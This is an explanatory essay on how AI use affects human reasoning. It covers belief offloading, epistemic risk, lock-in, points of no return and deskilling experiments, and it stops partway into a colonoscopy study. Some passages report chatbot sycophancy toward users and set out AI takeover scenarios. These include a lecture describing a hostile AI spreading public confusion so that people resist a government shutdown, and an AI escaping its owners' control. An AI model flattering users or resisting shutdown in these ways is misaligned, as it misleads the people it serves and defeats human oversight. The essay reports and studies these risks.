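# Irreversible effects of AI on human reasoning, and who makes the decisive choices

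## How AI became part of human reasoning

Epistemics refers to how people and societies work out what is true and what to do. It includes scientific methods, rules of evidence in court, and everyday research such as reading about a sore knee before ringing the doctor. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have increasingly used AI systems for this work. Researchers disagree about whether that makes human reasoning better or worse, and whether anyone could reverse the change if it turned out badly.

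Most of these systems are language models, which are programs that developers train on huge amounts of text, and now also on images, video and code, until they can produce fluent text. Developers then train them further to answer questions usefully. An AI agent is a language model with tools and some freedom to use them. It can browse the web, run other software and carry out a task of many steps for someone with little further instruction.

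Use of these systems is very common by late 2026, though far from universal. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months before, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of a November interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026. Its estimate for the second quarter was 18.8 percent, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. The share varies widely between countries. It is 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 33.0 percent in the United States, and it averages 28.8 percent in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South.

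All these numbers count users regardless of purpose, so someone who asks for a birthday poem once a week counts the same as someone who asks whether to have an operation. Health use is a better guide to how far AI has entered people's reasoning, because people have something to lose in decisions about their health. In the United States, 32 percent of adults had turned to a chatbot for health information within the past year, according to *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports from Pew Research Center polling that 49 percent of US adults have tried a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024.

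### From a question to an action

A sixty-year-old man with a worn-out knee might have two weeks to decide whether to accept the replacement joint his surgeon has offered or try a year of physiotherapy first. He would have to find information, weigh it, form a belief, decide, and act. AI can now take part in each of these steps.

He starts by looking things up. A few years ago he would have used a search engine and chosen which links to open. A chatbot gives him a single composed answer. Fry estimated that ChatGPT received roughly a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, counting requests, including health questions, that people would once have typed into a search engine. Of the chatbot users Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed in June, 44 percent had used a chatbot to get information about treatments and 42 percent to learn more about a diagnosis a doctor had given them.

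Next he has to judge how good the evidence for physiotherapy is and whether it applies to a knee as bad as his. AI differs most from older aids at this step. A calculator or a library catalogue did one narrow job and left the judging to its user. According to *AI as Part of Self* (2026), language models now generate explanations, pull evidence together, compare the alternatives and recommend an action. If the man asks for all of that, he only has to read the result and see whether he likes it.

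Then he forms a belief, or perhaps should admit that he can't yet. "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer, and it would send him back to the surgeon with better questions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The questions were designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, whether people had asked for it or simply saw it on the screen. People with access answered more questions, but they were right about a third as often as people without AI and felt nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing errors restored some of their caution, but far from all of it.

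The drop in accuracy is unsurprising, since the researchers chose questions the AI got wrong. A chatbot that is usually right would raise the man's accuracy on most days. The change in the threshold is more worrying. People seem to treat the presence of an answer as a reason to have an opinion, and that habit would do harm when the system is wrong and nobody has noticed.

Deciding comes after believing, and a decision doesn't always follow from the belief. The man may think surgery works better and still refuse it because he fears hospitals. People use AI for decisions too, and in the Pew survey 29 percent of chatbot users had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider at all. Money is one factor. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reported a survey by West Health and Gallup of more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025. Of those who had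 used AI for health information in the previous month, 27 percent were unwilling to pay for a doctor's appointment, and 14 percent could not afford one. More than half of respondents used AI before or after seeing a doctor, so for many it supplements professional care, but people who skip the visit have no professional to catch a mistake.

Last, he acts, and an agent can do even that for him. It could compare clinics, book the operation and move his other appointments. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect agents to gain much wider access to services such as health care, finance and government, and to their users' email, calendars and documents. Companies are also using agents across core business operations, and the number of daily users of Microsoft's assistant Copilot has grown more than fivefold, according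 to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026). The clinic may well use an agent to take the man's booking.

### Offloading a task and offloading a belief

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it unaided. It is an old and mostly harmless habit. People store passwords on a computer so they don't have to memorise them. They also tilt their heads to read a sideways page, which offloads the task onto the body rather than a tool. The known drawback is that long reliance can weaken the unaided ability. For instance, people tend not to remember a fact they expect to find again through a search engine.

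In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue that handing over a belief has further effects than handing over information such as a password, which commits nobody to anything. A belief such as "for someone like me, surgery now beats waiting" guides action and serves as a premise for other beliefs, and the person who holds it has to answer for it. They define belief offloading as using outside resources to form, maintain or revise a belief, intentionally or not, and give three conditions for it.

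- **Uptake.** The man adopts the belief at least partly because of how the AI framed, combined or recommended it. He need not be aware of this, and may feel that he worked it out alone.
- **Formation.** He reasons from the belief or acts on it, say by cancelling the physiotherapist.
- **Integration.** The belief stays with him after the conversation ends, in line with the AI's original output, and goes on steering what he thinks and does.

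His other beliefs may then change in a cascade. The paper borrows a psychological model in which beliefs are connected to one another, to evidence, and to what people think others believe. A change in one belief affects those connected to it, and a change in a central belief affects many. The man might conclude that physiotherapy is a waste of money in general, or that the chatbot knows more than his family doctor. The second conclusion matters far more because it will shape how he forms later beliefs.

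The definition is a little inconsistent. Guingrich and her co-authors first require all three conditions, then say that a case may already count when only uptake and formation hold, and that offloading is a matter of degree. It is probably best to read integration as the point at which an offloaded belief becomes hard to change.

An obvious objection is that patients have always got their medical beliefs from other people. As Marchal and colleagues point out, nobody can master every subject, and everyone depends on the testimony of experts. Guingrich and colleagues reply that a human witness passes on a belief someone already holds, while an AI generates a claim and frames it in a way the user would not have come up with alone. This reply is only partly convincing, since a surgeon also chooses which facts to stress. Their other point is stronger. Most users of language models talk to one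 of a few systems, chiefly ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An update to a single model can therefore push the beliefs of a great many people in the same direction at once, while a surgeon with odd opinions misleads only the patients of one hospital.

### Reasons and conclusions

How worrying this is depends a good deal on what the AI provides. It could answer the man's question by giving the reasons for surgery and for waiting and asking how far he needs to walk each day, without recommending either option. Or it could tell him that surgery is the better option in his case. Guingrich and colleagues call the first kind of exchange assisted and the second automated. In an assisted exchange, the user gets candidate reasons and works through them, exchanging questions with the AI. In an automated one, the user gets a conclusion, often in a neutral and authoritative tone, and takes it at face value.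 They also describe a more cautious arrangement, delegation, in which a person has the AI do research but makes the final judgment himself.

Knowing the reasons for a decision matters when one of them later turns out to be false. If the man knows that he chose surgery because exercise supposedly does nothing for a knee like his, a new study on exercise gives him cause to reconsider, but if he knows only the verdict, he has no reason to connect the study to his decision.

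Writers on other subjects have arrived at much the same rule. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) holds that AI should improve how citizens reason without influencing what they conclude. It recommends that AI offer several options instead of one, help only when people choose to switch it on, and deliberately make AI-written conclusions somewhat harder to reach. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes a classroom experiment on climate change in which researchers designed their AI to prompt students' thinking and withhold conclusions. They feared that finished answers would weaken students' sense of responsibility for what counts as knowledge.

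The distinction is less clear than it looks, however, because whoever picks the reasons can steer the conclusion, and the man is unlikely to miss an argument he never saw. That is presumably why Guingrich and colleagues still class the assisted exchange as belief offloading. Reasons make it easier for him to disagree later, but they don't guarantee that he will. The same model can also answer either way, and if he doesn't say which he wants, he gets the default set by the company that runs it.

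### Three mechanisms of decline, and a chance of improvement

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of what could go wrong. Its thirty authors include specialists in persuasion and misinformation as well as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They define "epistemic risks" as dangers to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep a healthy information environment. They name three main mechanisms by which AI could cause a general decline.

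Their account begins with persuasion and manipulation. People can misuse AI to manipulate markets or voters, to radicalise, to incite crime or to escalate a conflict. AI can also cause harm that nobody intends, for example through sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. A man who half wants an operation and lets it show may get back a well-written case for having it.

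The next mechanism is cognitive offloading, which Yang and colleagues say AI enables in a way that differs in kind from earlier technologies, with a risk of cognitive decline. *AI as Part of Self*, by contrast, stresses that outside aids such as writing and numeracy have always been part of human intelligence. It locates the danger more narrowly, in cases where AI takes over evaluation and people develop no new role to match. The evidence on lost ability is still partly correlational. For example, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich that linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, but either could cause the other.

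The remaining mechanism is the feedback loop, between people and AI systems or among AI systems alone. Suppose the man describes his decision on a patients' forum in phrases he took from the chatbot, and developers later train a new model on the forum. The next patient gets the same answer from the new model, checks it against the forum, and finds what looks like independent agreement. Such loops can narrow the range of ideas that people and machines both draw on. According to Yang and colleagues, they already make ideas more alike and may later also split people into groups that share little.

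They expect the mechanisms to strengthen one another. People who have stopped weighing evidence are easier to persuade, and what they write once persuaded goes back into the loop.

Yang and colleagues still think AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics". The man with the bad knee can get a patient explanation at midnight, at his own level, of research he could never have read before. Marchal and colleagues also see a chance to make specialised knowledge available to many more people. But Yang and colleagues add that the improvement "will not happen by default". They look for remedies in the design of AI systems, in the ways people interact with them, in institutions and in incentives.

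A reader's comment under *AI for epistemics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests one reason why it wouldn't happen by default. The commenter argues that AI improves fastest in fields with quick and easily obtained feedback, such as mathematics, coding and manipulating people. Philosophy and long-range strategy offer no such feedback. The man's decision about his knee lies somewhere in between, since he will not know for years whether he chose well and will never see how the other choice would have gone. But a company can find out in seconds whether he liked the answer. This is one person's reading of the trend, but it fits the worry about sycophancy rather well.

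Yang and colleagues end with a call for urgency, saying it may be critical to act before the capacity to respond erodes. That call presupposes answers to hard questions about whether the change can be undone, who makes the decisive choices, and how it could end. If the man gave up his chatbot, he might soon weigh evidence as he used to, but the same may not be true of a doctor who trained with AI from the start, or of a body of medical writing that AI has already reshaped. He can pick a different chatbot, but he has no say in how any of them answers by default. *What's important in AI for epistemics* points to frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, as making these choices, along with governments, whose access to those models would give them a large advantage in improving how people reason, if they wanted to. Patients might eventually understand their own cases better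 than any generation before them, or they might hold confident medical opinions that neither they nor their doctors can explain.

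## What would make the change irreversible

People can mean different things when they call a change irreversible. A surgeon who has replaced a knee cannot put the old one back. A doctor who used AI all through training could probably still learn to weigh evidence unaided, but it might take years that no hospital will pay for. A patient who trusts his chatbot more than his surgeon may see no reason to stop, and there may be none if the chatbot is usually right.

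### Terms that people run together

A process is path dependent when early events change where it ends up. For example, a hospital might buy one company's record software because the hospital's first manager happened to know it. The staff learn it and teach it to new staff, and twenty years later the hospital still uses it. The software may be perfectly good, and the hospital could still replace it.

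A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a process moves by itself to a different stable state. A man in a canoe can lean further out with little effect until, at a certain angle, the canoe rolls over by itself. Hysteresis means that removing the cause of a change does not restore the earlier state. When the man stops leaning, the canoe stays upside down. Hysteresis also occurs without a tipping point, as when a paper clip bends little by little and stays bent.

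A belief, value or arrangement is locked in when it is dominant and resists change, even against good evidence. A surgeons' society might keep recommending an operation after trials have shown it to be useless, because its members trained for it, earn their living from it and examine one another on it.

A point of no return is the last moment at which a named group could still prevent or undo an outcome. In a knee replacement, the patient can refuse until the anaesthetic puts him under, and the surgeon can stop until the saw cuts through the bone. The patient finds out whether he can manage the stairs months later, when it is too late for either of them to prevent the operation.

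### A model that keeps them apart

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, gives a small mathematical model in which the tipping point and the limit of recovery fall in different places. It follows a community's "adaptive capacity", *z*, which runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how well people can diagnose and solve unfamiliar problems. They maintain it by exploring: searching, testing and correcting their own errors. AI use, *a*, also runs from 0 to 1, and in the main case it replaces some of that exploration, *s*. With the numbers from Battu's worked example, the equations are:

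s = 0.85 − 0.60a

dz/dt = 4s·z²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

In the second equation, the first term represents growth through practice, and the second term represents decay through disuse. Growth depends on the square of *z* because a community that has lost most of its capacity has few mentors and working routines left to rebuild it with.

Without AI, capacity settles at about 0.95, unless it is below a threshold of about 0.05, in which case it decays to zero. As AI use rises, the level where capacity settles falls and the threshold rises. At half use they are 0.71 and 0.29. They meet and disappear at the tipping point, a use of about 0.58. If use stays above that point, capacity falls towards zero, whatever level it started from.

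A community that has crossed the tipping point can still recover, however. Suppose its capacity has fallen to 0.2. If people give up AI, capacity climbs back to 0.95. If they only cut their use to a half, capacity keeps falling, because the threshold at that level of use is 0.29. Once capacity is below 0.05, even giving up AI fails, and only direct rebuilding such as apprenticeships, protected practice or retraining can help. The point of no return therefore depends on what the community can do to recover, and a community that can retrain people on a large scale may not have one.

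The numbers are illustrative and not based on data. In this example, people would have to lose nearly all their capacity before abstaining from AI stopped restoring it, which is rather reassuring, but other numbers would move the threshold. The trap also depends on the assumption that weak capacity is disproportionately hard to rebuild. Battu notes that recovery is smooth if rebuilding is relatively easiest when capacity is low. If AI adds to exploration, for example by making users attempt a diagnosis before it answers, more AI raises capacity and the main result reverses.

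### Impossible, too costly or unwanted

People who say a society is stuck with a technology usually mean that replacing it would be too expensive. The best-known dispute is about the typewriter keyboard. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout became dominant because of early accidents. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout, so the world kept a layout supposedly slower than the one August Dvorak patented in 1936. In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur published a general model in which buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A lucky run of early buyers can put one so far ahead that all later buyers choose it, even those who would otherwise have preferred the other, and the winner may be the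 worse of the two.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that nobody had shown Dvorak's layout to be much better. The US Navy's favourable wartime trial was poorly controlled, and Dvorak himself seems to have been involved in it. A government trial in 1956 found that retraining typists did not pay. In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three kinds of path dependence: one that does no harm, one that people regret only in hindsight, and one in which people pass up a better option that they know about and could feasibly reach. Only the third would count against the market, and they thought it rare because someone could make money by arranging any switch that was worth more than it cost.

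Liebowitz and Margolis make a good argument about keyboards, but it applies poorly to reasoning. A person who uses AI gets the whole benefit of a quick answer today, while much of the benefit of staying able to handle unfamiliar problems goes to other people, who would have learned from that person's public reasoning or mentoring. In Battu's model, this is why people who each act sensibly can together use more AI than is good for them, and nobody stands to earn much by arranging the switch back. The argument also assumes that buyers can tell which option is better, an ability that a decline in reasoning would damage.

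People may also be able to undo a change without undue hardship and still never do it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, treats this as one of the central cases. In it, a group in power shapes society in a certain way and could always change its views and alter society again, but won't. MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward term for this because it suggests a state that nobody could leave. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in*, on which a feature of the world is locked in once the range of its plausible long-run outcomes has become much smaller. Besides stubborn beliefs, this would include a contest between two countries that settles who governs the world, even if the winner's policies then change every decade.

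### The last chance to act

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people who plan their careers around the day AI takes control of the world should instead plan around the day they lose the ability to change the outcome, which may come years earlier. He gave three examples of how this could happen. A laboratory might still have a dangerous AI contained while rivals are about to build their own and nobody has time to convince them of the risk. AI might be so widespread in the economy and so profitable that political opposition to slowing down is too strong. Or persuasion tools might have ruined collective reasoning in the places that matter, so that nobody could get governments or AI projects to take the danger seriously.

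The persuasion example bears directly on human reasoning, because in it people lose the chance to act when they stop reasoning well. Kokotajlo (2020) developed the example in *Persuasion Tools*. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, so that collective reasoning would get worse, but not massively. Even a small decline would matter, because a society that reasons worse is worse at noticing and solving its problems, and so runs out of time sooner.

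The point of no return is less definite than the word "date" suggests, because it depends on who loses influence and over what. Kokotajlo defines it as the day that "we AI risk reducers" lose significant influence, but a government or the head of an AI company might keep theirs for years afterwards. People might also have no chance left of stopping the spread of chatbots in schools while they can still easily decide what the chatbots do there. Kokotajlo himself allowed that influence might decline over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. In that case, any single date depends on how much loss one counts as significant. A claim that it is "too late" therefore means little unless the speaker says who can no longer do what, though Kokotajlo's argument still holds as advice on planning.

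### Four tests

Four questions bring these distinctions to bear on a particular change in how people reason.

- The recovery test: does the ability return when people stop using AI?
- The relearning test: do people and records remain from which others could learn it again?
- The withdrawal test: can some actor still get people to stop, or to use AI differently?
- The recognition test: would those affected still recognise a reason to?

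An ability that fails the recovery test shows hysteresis, which is a nuisance but not a disaster while teachers remain. If it also fails the relearning test, it is lost in the strict sense, and people would have to reinvent it. The withdrawal and recognition tests concern whether people will restore an ability when they still can. A population could be able to relearn a skill and never do so, either because no company or government can change the course of events or because nobody sees the point of relearning it.

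The recognition test needs care because people who don't want to go back are often right. Few engineers miss their tables of logarithms, for example. The important question is whether people who decline to go back could tell if they were missing something. An older surgeon who has worked both with and without AI can compare the two, but a younger one who has only worked with it has to rely on someone else's account of the difference, which is even less reliable if it comes from an AI.

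### Memory, arithmetic and the tools of Tasmania

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects that writing will make people forgetful. The king was right that people who can look things up memorise less, but the ability to memorise passes the recovery and relearning tests fairly easily. Roman textbooks describe the method of placing items along an imagined route, and Martin Dresler and colleagues taught it to ordinary adults in an experiment published in 2017. After about six weeks of daily practice, they could recall 62 words from a list of 72, up from 26. Nobody could now withdraw writing from society, but any one person can still memorise a text instead of looking it up, as actors and people who memorise the Quran do. Most other people see no reason to. The permanent loss is the poems and genealogies that people memorised and never wrote down.

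Calculators look milder still. Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies found that using them did not hinder pupils' mathematical skills, and a school can quickly withdraw them from an exam. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) also places them in the safe region of its mathematical model of dependence. It cites the PISA tests, in which the average mathematics score of the OECD's mostly rich countries fell by only 5.6 percent between 2003 and 2022. This is weak evidence about calculators in either direction, because they were common long before 2003 and more than half the fall came after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures.

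Primary's *Language models could trigger sudden shifts toward persistent cognitive dependence* (2026) suggests why the good record of earlier tools, which also caused worry, may be a poor guide to language models. Writing, mathematical notation and search engines changed how information moved, but they left people with the reasoning skills needed to assess it. Language models can take over the judging too, so the good record of tools that did one step of a task gives much less support for optimism about them.

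In Tasmania, people may have lost skills for good. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had a much simpler toolkit than people on the mainland, and archaeologists have found that their ancestors once made bone tools and later stopped. In a 2004 paper the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this by the number of people learning from one another. In his model each learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies turn out worse than the original, by an average amount α, but copies vary, with a spread β, and now and then one turns out better. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by:

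−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A larger group produces more copies that turn out unusually well by chance, and the next generation copies the best of those. Below a certain group size, the skill declines. If the average loss in copying is 7 times the spread, a skill needs about 620 learners to survive, and at 9 times the spread it needs about 4,550. An isolated population could therefore keep its easy skills and lose its hard ones even though nobody had become less intelligent or diligent.

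Henrich's critics dispute both the model and the facts. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' toolkits vary with the risks of their environment and how far they travel, rather than with population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that studies of real societies don't support the model's account of learning, since people often learn from their parents rather than from the best craftsman. Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up certain tools and fishing because they could get more from other food for the same effort. If so, they chose a change that suited them, much as engineers did when they gave up log tables.

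Either way, the case shows how the relearning test can fail. The islanders had no written instructions, so once the last skilled maker had died, nobody on the island could teach them. People on the mainland still knew how to make many of the missing tools. Although the modern world has far more people and far better records, a record is seldom enough to teach a skill. A hospital with excellent textbooks but no one who had ever made a diagnosis unaided would struggle to relearn how.

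### Why AI could make lock-in last longer

Rulers and priesthoods have often tried to keep people's beliefs from changing, but they eventually failed because they died, their successors disagreed with them, an invention upset the social order, or a foreign power arrived. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any mental work a human can, would remove many of these causes and could let institutions pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years.

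MacAskill's essay describes how a dominant government could make a constitution last. The government could train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and give that AGI authority over the machines that do police and military work. It could store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster would destroy them all. It could also reload the original from time to time to check whether the working versions had drifted as they learned.

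Other technologies could reinforce this. Rulers might live indefinitely or leave behind digital copies of themselves. They might also design the minds that come after them, which matters more for reasoning. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances partly because old scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. A society that could choose the next generation's opinions might lose that source of correction, even without a dictator. Citizens designed to approve of their government would never rebel and would completely fail the recognition test.

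A group that can secure power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Forethought calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come well before anyone has the means to hold power for ever.

One objection is that the effects of anything people do now will eventually disappear, as such effects always seem to have done. MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, just as a roulette ball moves wildly for a while and then stays in one slot. This shows only that history could settle down. MacAskill says he is not confident that it will, but he estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be.

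The escape-velocity argument also needs every stage to succeed. If the first stage lasts ten years and each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, ten stages cover about ten thousand years. With a 90 percent chance of success at each stage, the group has a 35 percent chance of lasting that long, which is still far higher than the chance for any government that has existed. A truly indefinite lock-in would require the chance of failure to keep shrinking from stage to stage.

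A more practical difficulty is that the scheme depends on an AGI that reliably does what its owners meant. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI much better than humans at almost everything (introduction to *Paul Christiano*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview; Patel, 2026). Someone trying to rule forever might therefore fail. But that would be little help to everyone else, because the AI that escaped his control could use the same methods to hold on to its own goals.

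### Claims that the point is past or near

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing returns. Fortune (2025) took him to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and noted that people hotly debated whether that had happened. The rest of Altman's essay is milder. He described AI's help with AI research as only a "larval version" of self-improvement, and pointed to economic gains that pay for more data centres, which bring more gains. He also wrote that society adapts quickly and should decide the broad bounds within which people use AI. He named no loss to human reasoning, and the essay seems to describe nothing irreversible except perhaps the scientific discoveries behind current systems, which people are unlikely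 to forget. A construction boom is costly to stop, but governments and investors have stopped booms before.

In November 2026, in the first of three lectures he gave in Toronto, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but said he was speaking for himself. By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth, and that any one person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. He put the three-year risk at something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. For the next year alone, he put it closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. On his account, the irreversible change would be the loss of human control over AI, which has not yet happened.

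The developers' own last chance could come before the takeover, as in Kokotajlo's argument. Christiano thinks AI companies guard their work so badly that a rival state could steal a very powerful model or the methods behind it. A company that then wanted to slow down for safety would see the rival racing ahead and might feel unable to stop. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which would take months and possibly a year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. On that view, the withdrawal test still has a positive answer, but that answer depends on the staff of two companies.

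*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture on how a hostile AI could exploit human reasoning. The speaker described a government trying to shut the AI down while it spreads confusion about what is happening. The public could not tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame, and might well resist the shutdown. The government would still have the power to act, but people would no longer see why they should let it. Gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over institutions as AI replaces the work people did for them, might need no such hostile act. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported in October 2026 that researchers think the time to prepare for it is now, which implies that they think preparation can still help.

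Other writers say that reasoning itself is near or past the point of no return. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) models dependence on language models as something that spreads through a population. The Russian magazine Компьютерра covered the paper in an article headlined "Point of no return" (Залавская, 2026, *Точка невозврата*). The subtitle says the article will explain why the change is irreversible, but the summary says only that it will explain why dependence is easier to prevent than to reverse. That is a claim about how hard dependence is to reverse, and the paper itself has a section on possible interventions.

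Park and colleagues go further and place the critical threshold at an AI capability of about 0.85 of expert level. In their model, people delegate more to AI as it becomes more capable relative to them, and lose ability as they delegate. In their simulations, human capability settles above 0.80 of its maximum as long as AI scores below 0.80 of expert level, but drops to 0.59 when AI reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 when AI reaches 0.90. They average GPT-4's results on four examinations and benchmarks to put it at 0.86 in March 2023, so by this measure AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. However, an examination score is a doubtful measure of how much of people's thinking a system can take over. They also fitted the rates of forgetting in medicine, aviation and other fields to a single observation each, and they admit that such a fit cannot test the model.

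The paper calls the dependent state nearly irreversible and says that even removing AI completely could not restore the lost ability. But by its own learning equation, if people stopped delegating, a population with no ability at all would regain half of the maximum in about 4.6 times the model's basic learning time (one divided by the learning rate), whereas the paper gives a figure of a hundred times. The model predicts permanent dependence mainly because it predicts that people will keep delegating, under pressure from others who do the same.

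## Loss of individual reasoning skill, and whether it returns

Experiments could settle whether an ability comes back when people stop using AI. Most so far have answered the easier question of how well people do in the minutes after a researcher takes the AI away.

Suppose a student does an hour of statistics homework with a chatbot and then fails at a problem without it. She may need time to readjust to working alone, and do better after a short break. She may have lost an ability she had a year ago because she stopped practicing, which is called deskilling. Or she may never have learned, because the chatbot did every exercise that would have taught her. A single test gives the same result in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what she could do beforehand and test her again weeks later.

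Deskilling and failure to learn could threaten a person's future reasoning, but a brief drop after homework does not. Failure to learn is probably harder to repair than deskilling. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he relearned forgotten lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, and people often relearn lost skills faster too. Someone who never had the skill doesn't have this advantage, and may not know that they lack the skill.

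### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on the immediate drop. The three randomised experiments had 1,222 participants in total, and sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes.

In the first experiment, 354 Americans recruited online worked through fifteen fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar during the first twelve. The researchers had given the model every problem and its solution, so participants only had to type "answer?". Then the researchers removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. On those three, the average solve rate was 0.57 in the AI group and 0.74 in the control group. The AI group also had a higher skip rate, 0.20 against 0.11. There was no penalty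 for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues take a skip to mean that the person had stopped trying.

The first experiment has a selection problem. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. This filter and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore kept most of its weakest members while the control group lost its own, which would produce a gap even if AI had no effect.

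The second experiment fixed this. Its 667 participants did three easy problems before anyone saw the AI, and the researchers used those to decide whom to leave out, removing about an eighth of each group. The gap shrank to 0.71 against 0.77, or from 0.45 standard deviations to 0.20, but did not disappear. The skip rate was 0.10 in the AI group and 0.07 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.239).

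The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The 201 participants answered five questions with or without AI, then three alone. On those three, the solve rate was 0.76 for people who had used AI and 0.89 for those who had not. The skip rates were 0.08 and 0.01, with any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. The evidence that people give up sooner after using AI is therefore decent for reading and rather weak for fractions.

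At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the AI. The 61 percent who had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65 percent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, practically the same as the control group. Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this difference doesn't show that hints are safe and answers are harmful, and Liu and colleagues warn that the pattern may not be causal. Their data suggest that it isn't entirely causal. People who had the sidebar but never used it solved 89 percent, well above the control group. Neither group had any help, so the people who never used the sidebar were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the three easy problems did not differ significantly.

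Missed practice may also explain some of the gap. Just before the test, the control group had worked through eleven problems alone and had seen the correct solution after each mistake. Many in the AI group had worked through few or none, so their skill may have stayed the same rather than declined.

Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use. They suggest it could build up because unaided work feels slower after a run of instant answers, so people offload more, which makes unaided work feel slower still. They also think people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but fifteen-minute sessions can't test them.

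### Doctors before, during and after AI

Colonoscopy provides better evidence about people who already have a skill to lose. The doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for growths, above all adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything suspicious. A doctor's detection rate is a standard measure of quality, so researchers can see whether it changes.

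Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to a review by Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study with Budzyń, told Fortune (Rogelberg, 2025) that the result surprised him, and he put it down partly to over-reliance on AI.

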